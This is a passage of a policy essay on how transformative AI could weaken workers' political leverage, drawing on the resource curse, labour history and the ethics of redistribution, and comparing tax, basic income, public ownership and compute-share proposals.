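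Each step in this direction can look like good management. A minister replaces a slow office with fast software, and the public is pleased. An army adopts autonomous weapons because a rival has them. Firms that replace workers spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. They also describe a worse one in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to buy food. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

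Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, worries more about the people who control the AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that owners of capital, skilled workers and labourers have always needed one another, and that AI with capable robots would end this. The rich would then have no incentive to support a basic income. He imagines a few companies in the United States and China absorbing industries such as energy and logistics until they could cut a whole country off from essential software, much as a union calls a national strike. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for. His closest precedent is the fate of indigenous societies under colonialism. The comparison fits best in places like Australia, where many settlers wanted the land far more than its inhabitants' labour.

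Amodei shares the concern and says that democracy ultimately depends on the population being economically necessary. He compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth at its peak was about 2 per cent of American output. The same share now would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei expects the largest AI fortunes to run into trillions. His warning is poor advertising for his own company, which is part of the problem he describes.

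Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual scenarios like Kulveit's, every feedback makes the danger worse and hardly anyone resists. Societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and change course, and the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives. This makes it much less likely that people would lose power without noticing, but who would win the conflict is unclear. Workers who expect AI to replace them have a reason to act while their employers still need them.

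### What oil states show

Drago and Laine took their title from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have worse governments than other countries. One explanation is that a ruler with oil money doesn't have to tax people, so he doesn't have to bargain with them.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle took the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they fear revolt. Oil wealth therefore does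 not have to impoverish a population. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly cites Oman and Saudi Arabia as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Economists also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past over two centuries and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that foreign companies had kept. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political damage depends on the money going directly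 to the ruler, as taxes on a few AI firms would.

Norway is the standard counterexample. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Most rich countries would meet AI with institutions closer to Norway's than to Equatorial Guinea's, which is a reason for hope. But about 70 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue still comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, the army and the oil platforms. Norway therefore shows that a good democracy can handle a great deal of unearned money, but not whether one would survive if it didn't need its citizens' work.

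In Qatar, migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce, yet citizens get nearly all the welfare benefits, including a minimum pension worth more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues offer this as a glimpse of a future in which all of humanity lives like Qatari citizens, with machines in place of the migrants. It is good evidence that people can live well on other people's work, and also that being needed doesn't by itself earn anyone a fair share, since the migrants are indispensable. But Qatar is a monarchy, and its citizens don't have much power over the government that pays them.

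### Strikes and votes

Some historical evidence supports the view that labour won people the vote. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. The link was unusually direct in Belgium, where workers held a general strike in April 1893. Within about a week, parliament gave the vote to all men over 25, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes.

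But the American South depended on enslaved people's labour for generations and gave them no vote. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, though the country could hardly have managed without their work. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work without suffering more than their employer does. The Belgians gained power from being needed because they could stop work together.

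Having the right to vote is also different from having to win it. Democracies have let unemployed and retired people vote for a century without asking what they contribute. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the general objection that if AI takes over much of the economy, people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. The law also protects people's shares whether or not they have ever had a job, and some families have lived on dividends for generations.

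Votes may matter less if those in power can shape what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support and can pay to change opinions. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the group divides the public faster, because a little persuasion can swing an evenly split vote. When two groups compete, the model's result is less clear, since each may instead try to unite the public behind itself and lock out its rival. Competition between parties therefore offers some protection, but not reliably.

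The other reply concerns force. According to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), Daron Acemoglu and co-authors modelled a government that can respond to automation by redistributing income, limiting the machines or repressing the people who lose out. In their model, automation and repression reinforce each other. This reply is more worrying, because the right to vote depends on officials who count votes honestly and soldiers who will not fire on a crowd. Property is vulnerable in the same way, since shares have value only if courts enforce their owners' rights.

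The danger therefore seems greatest where elections are already weak, and greater if governments automate their police and armies than if they automate only their offices. A country could lose most of its jobs and remain a democracy if people still controlled its courts, ballots and weapons. Writers on the intelligence curse are right that no country has yet done this, but there is also no case of a country losing its democracy this way.

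### Who has a claim to a share

A government willing to share the income from machines would still have to justify taking it from their owners, and decide how much to take. People usually defend a wage by saying the worker earned it, but that argument fails for most people when wages vanish. A retired accountant can point to 40 years of work, and a novelist can say AI companies trained their models on her books. A 25-year-old who has never had a job has no such claim, and neither will her children.

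The owners also have a weak case that they deserve their income. Someone who inherits shares in a data centre has done no more for the economy than the 25-year-old. They do better to argue, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that people are entitled to whatever they got through fair exchange or gift, whether or not they deserve it. Nozick's most famous objection to redistribution was that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, since the worker spends some hours working for others. A tax on a machine's earnings makes nobody work, so that objection has little force in an automated economy, though Nozick would still have called the tax a violation of property rights.

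People who no longer contribute to the economy can still claim support on the basis of need, because a hungry person's claim never depended on having contributed. People in other countries can make the same claim. But once someone has food, a home and medical care, need gives them little claim to anything more, however fast the economy grows.

Citizens can govern a country together as equals only if none of them is so poor that others can buy or frighten them, so the poorest incomes have to keep some proportion to the largest fortunes. Alaska comes close to acting on this idea. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, babies included, an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. But a dividend limited to American citizens would exclude a translator in Nairobi who loses her clients to American software. Drago and Laine fear that people's incomes could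 depend on their country of birth even more than they do now.

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth had once belonged to everyone, so landowners owed the community a rent, which should fund a lump sum for every young adult and a pension for every older person. Herbert Simon, who had told Heilbroner not to worry about automation, made a similar argument about knowledge in a 2000 essay for *Boston Review*. He attributed about 90 per cent of income in rich countries to inherited social capital, mainly stored knowledge, since their people don't work nine times as hard as people in poor ones. He thought society had moral grounds to tax that share. A claim based on inherited knowledge also extends beyond national borders.

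Simon's argument suits AI well, because developers train models on much of what people have ever written down. Knowledge differs from land, since a firm that uses calculus leaves just as much calculus for everyone else. That weakens the idea that the firm has taken something, but it still did not make most of what its product relies on. It is harder to decide how large the share should be, because Simon's 90 per cent is a rough guess and the people who built the chips and wrote the software also have a claim.

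Desert is the only one of these grounds that depends on contribution. Equal citizenship seems the strongest basis for a national payment because it justifies paying everyone and increasing the payment as the economy grows. Inherited knowledge gives the best reason for sending some of the money abroad.

### Living without wages

Barnett, who forecast for Epoch AI that wages might well fall below subsistence, still expects most people to be far better off. *Life after work*, which he co-wrote, compares the end of jobs with the end of child labour. Machines made families rich enough to stop sending their children to work, and society came to see childhood as a time for school and play. He and his co-authors expect the same to happen to adults. People would live on investments, rent and state payments, and the economy would be so much richer that even a little capital would probably be enough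 for a comfortable life. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

American taxes fall mainly on wages, which collapse in this scenario, so revenue would rise tenfold only if the government first found something else to tax. The comparison with child labour has a similar problem, because the children who stopped working had parents who still earned wages.

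Owning a little capital may be enough for some people. If a couple's $50,000 of shares grew tenfold, they could draw 4 per cent a year, or $20,000. But many people own almost nothing, so the same growth would give them very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything. Startups, where many of the AI gains might go, have even fewer owners.

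Barnett and his co-authors admit that people with negligible capital might starve if they had only their wages. They think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because the rich have so far been unable to stop redistribution. They argue that progressive income tax would have been abolished long ago if wealthy people controlled politics. This is a reasonable point about the present, but the evidence comes entirely from economies in which the rich needed everyone else to work. It also offers little to the billions of people who live outside rich democracies.

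### What to tax

*Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, examines what governments could tax once wages are only a small share of national income. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which had no say in the paper.) If workers get 60 per cent of national income and pay 30 per cent tax, the state collects 18 per cent of national income. If workers get 5 per cent, the same rate raises 1.5 per cent, and even a 100 per cent tax would raise only 5 per cent.

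At this stage people would still consume most of what the economy makes, so Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax spending. With a 25 per cent tax on purchases, £100 buys £80 worth of goods. The effect is the same as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent levy on existing wealth, so the tax reaches shareholders who have never worked. It also takes the same share whether people spend now or in 30 years, while a yearly tax on investment returns takes a larger share the longer they save. At 5 per cent interest, £100 grows to £432 in 30 years, but a 20 per cent tax on the interest cuts that to £324. A tax on returns would therefore discourage people from building the machines that everybody would depend on.

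In a later stage, AI systems might absorb most resources, for instance by building more computers, and people's spending would be too small a part of the economy to raise much tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI-owned capital to harvesting a forest, where cutting too much now leaves less for later and cutting nothing brings no benefit. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. If the capital grew by 10 per cent a year before tax, both it and the tax revenue would still grow by about 6 per cent a year. The calculation assumes that someone can still collect the tax from the AI systems.

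Growiec and colleagues reach a different ranking by asking which ingredient of production will be scarce. Anyone can copy software cheaply, so they expect its share of income to shrink to almost nothing once AI can do all essential work. The owners of the computers and robots would then receive nearly all income. A token tax, which charges for each small unit of text or images that AI produces, might help at first but would eventually do little to reduce inequality. Korinek and Lockwood see a use for token taxes only as a way to tax households' own spending on AI.

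Growiec and colleagues prefer to tax the hardware or spread its ownership, while Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing compute too early would slow investment. Waiting may be better for a country with a small AI industry where most people still earn wages, because an early tax could cost more in lost growth than it raises. But if a handful of firms already own the machines that do most of the work, waiting gives them time to become too powerful to tax. In either case, firms can move capital abroad. A country could limit this problem by basing each firm's contribution on its sales there, since customers can't move as easily as computers.

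### Payments, shares and jobs

A basic income, an equal payment to everyone with no conditions, is the simplest way to pass the money on. Paying $12,000 a year to 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, about a tenth of national output. If output grew tenfold, it would cost about a hundredth. Drago and Laine point out that this growth may come too late, because AI could replace office workers some years before robots produce it. Recipients also have to trust each new government to keep paying. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the oil dividend when the state ran short of money, even though Alaska is a democracy and most voters received the dividend.

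Ownership might be harder to take away. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public funds that hold shares in AI companies, windfall clauses in which companies promise to give away exceptional profits, and universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares. These would pay out more if AI transforms the economy than if it doesn't, so countries can start before they know whether it will. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for an equity tax that would create public ownership of AI firms.

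A public stake in AI companies would have to be large to fund a basic income. Amodei imagines these companies and their suppliers being worth about $30 trillion. A tenth of that, divided among 340 million Americans, is about $8,800 each, which would pay $350 a year at a 4 per cent return. At the same return, a public fund would need about $80 trillion to pay every adult the $12,000 basic income, more than twice the value Amodei imagines. Early shares are therefore useful insurance, but they could replace wages only if the fund owned much of the economy or the economy grew enormously.

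People would also have to be barred from selling their shares, or the poorest would sell when they first ran short of money and ownership would become concentrated again, as Growiec and colleagues note. A similar plan would give people shares of the world's compute, which they could use, rent out or lend to a cause they support. The law should promise each person a fixed fraction of the total, because a fixed number of chips would lose value as companies built more. Growiec and colleagues also describe a plan in which governments cap the number of robots and computers, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would need a permit before they could build, which makes the charge harder to avoid, but they could still build in a country that had not joined.

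The case for a job guarantee, under which the state would employ anyone who wanted work, rests on evidence that a job can do people more good than the same amount of cash. Korinek and a co-author have argued that tying payments to work makes sense only if work benefits people in ways they overlook when they choose for themselves. The jobs would also cost more than the cash alone, because someone has to organise them. They would not restore the power the Belgian strikers had, because stopping unneeded work would not hurt anyone.

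The proposals also differ in what a hostile government would have to do to cut people off.

| Proposal | Main weak point | How a government could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Needs a tax that still raises money without wages | Cut it in the next budget |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | May be too small to live on | Spend the fund or stop the dividend |
| Personal shares in capital or compute | Existing owners have to give up a large stake | Confiscate property from millions of people |
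| Permits for robots and computers | Needs agreement between countries | Keep the proceeds |
| Job guarantee | Costs more than cash and creates little bargaining power | Close the scheme |

Personal shares are the hardest to take away, which is a good reason to prefer them where they are worth enough. They could also supplement a basic income, which would still have to support people while the shares were worth little.

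Supporters of a token tax argue that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to do so, and the same argument applies to every proposal in the table. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, Drago and Laine call work most people's main bargaining chip and urge them to gain ownership of AI instead of hoping for a basic income. In late 2026 employers still need most of their workers, so a union that wants shares for its members can credibly threaten to strike.
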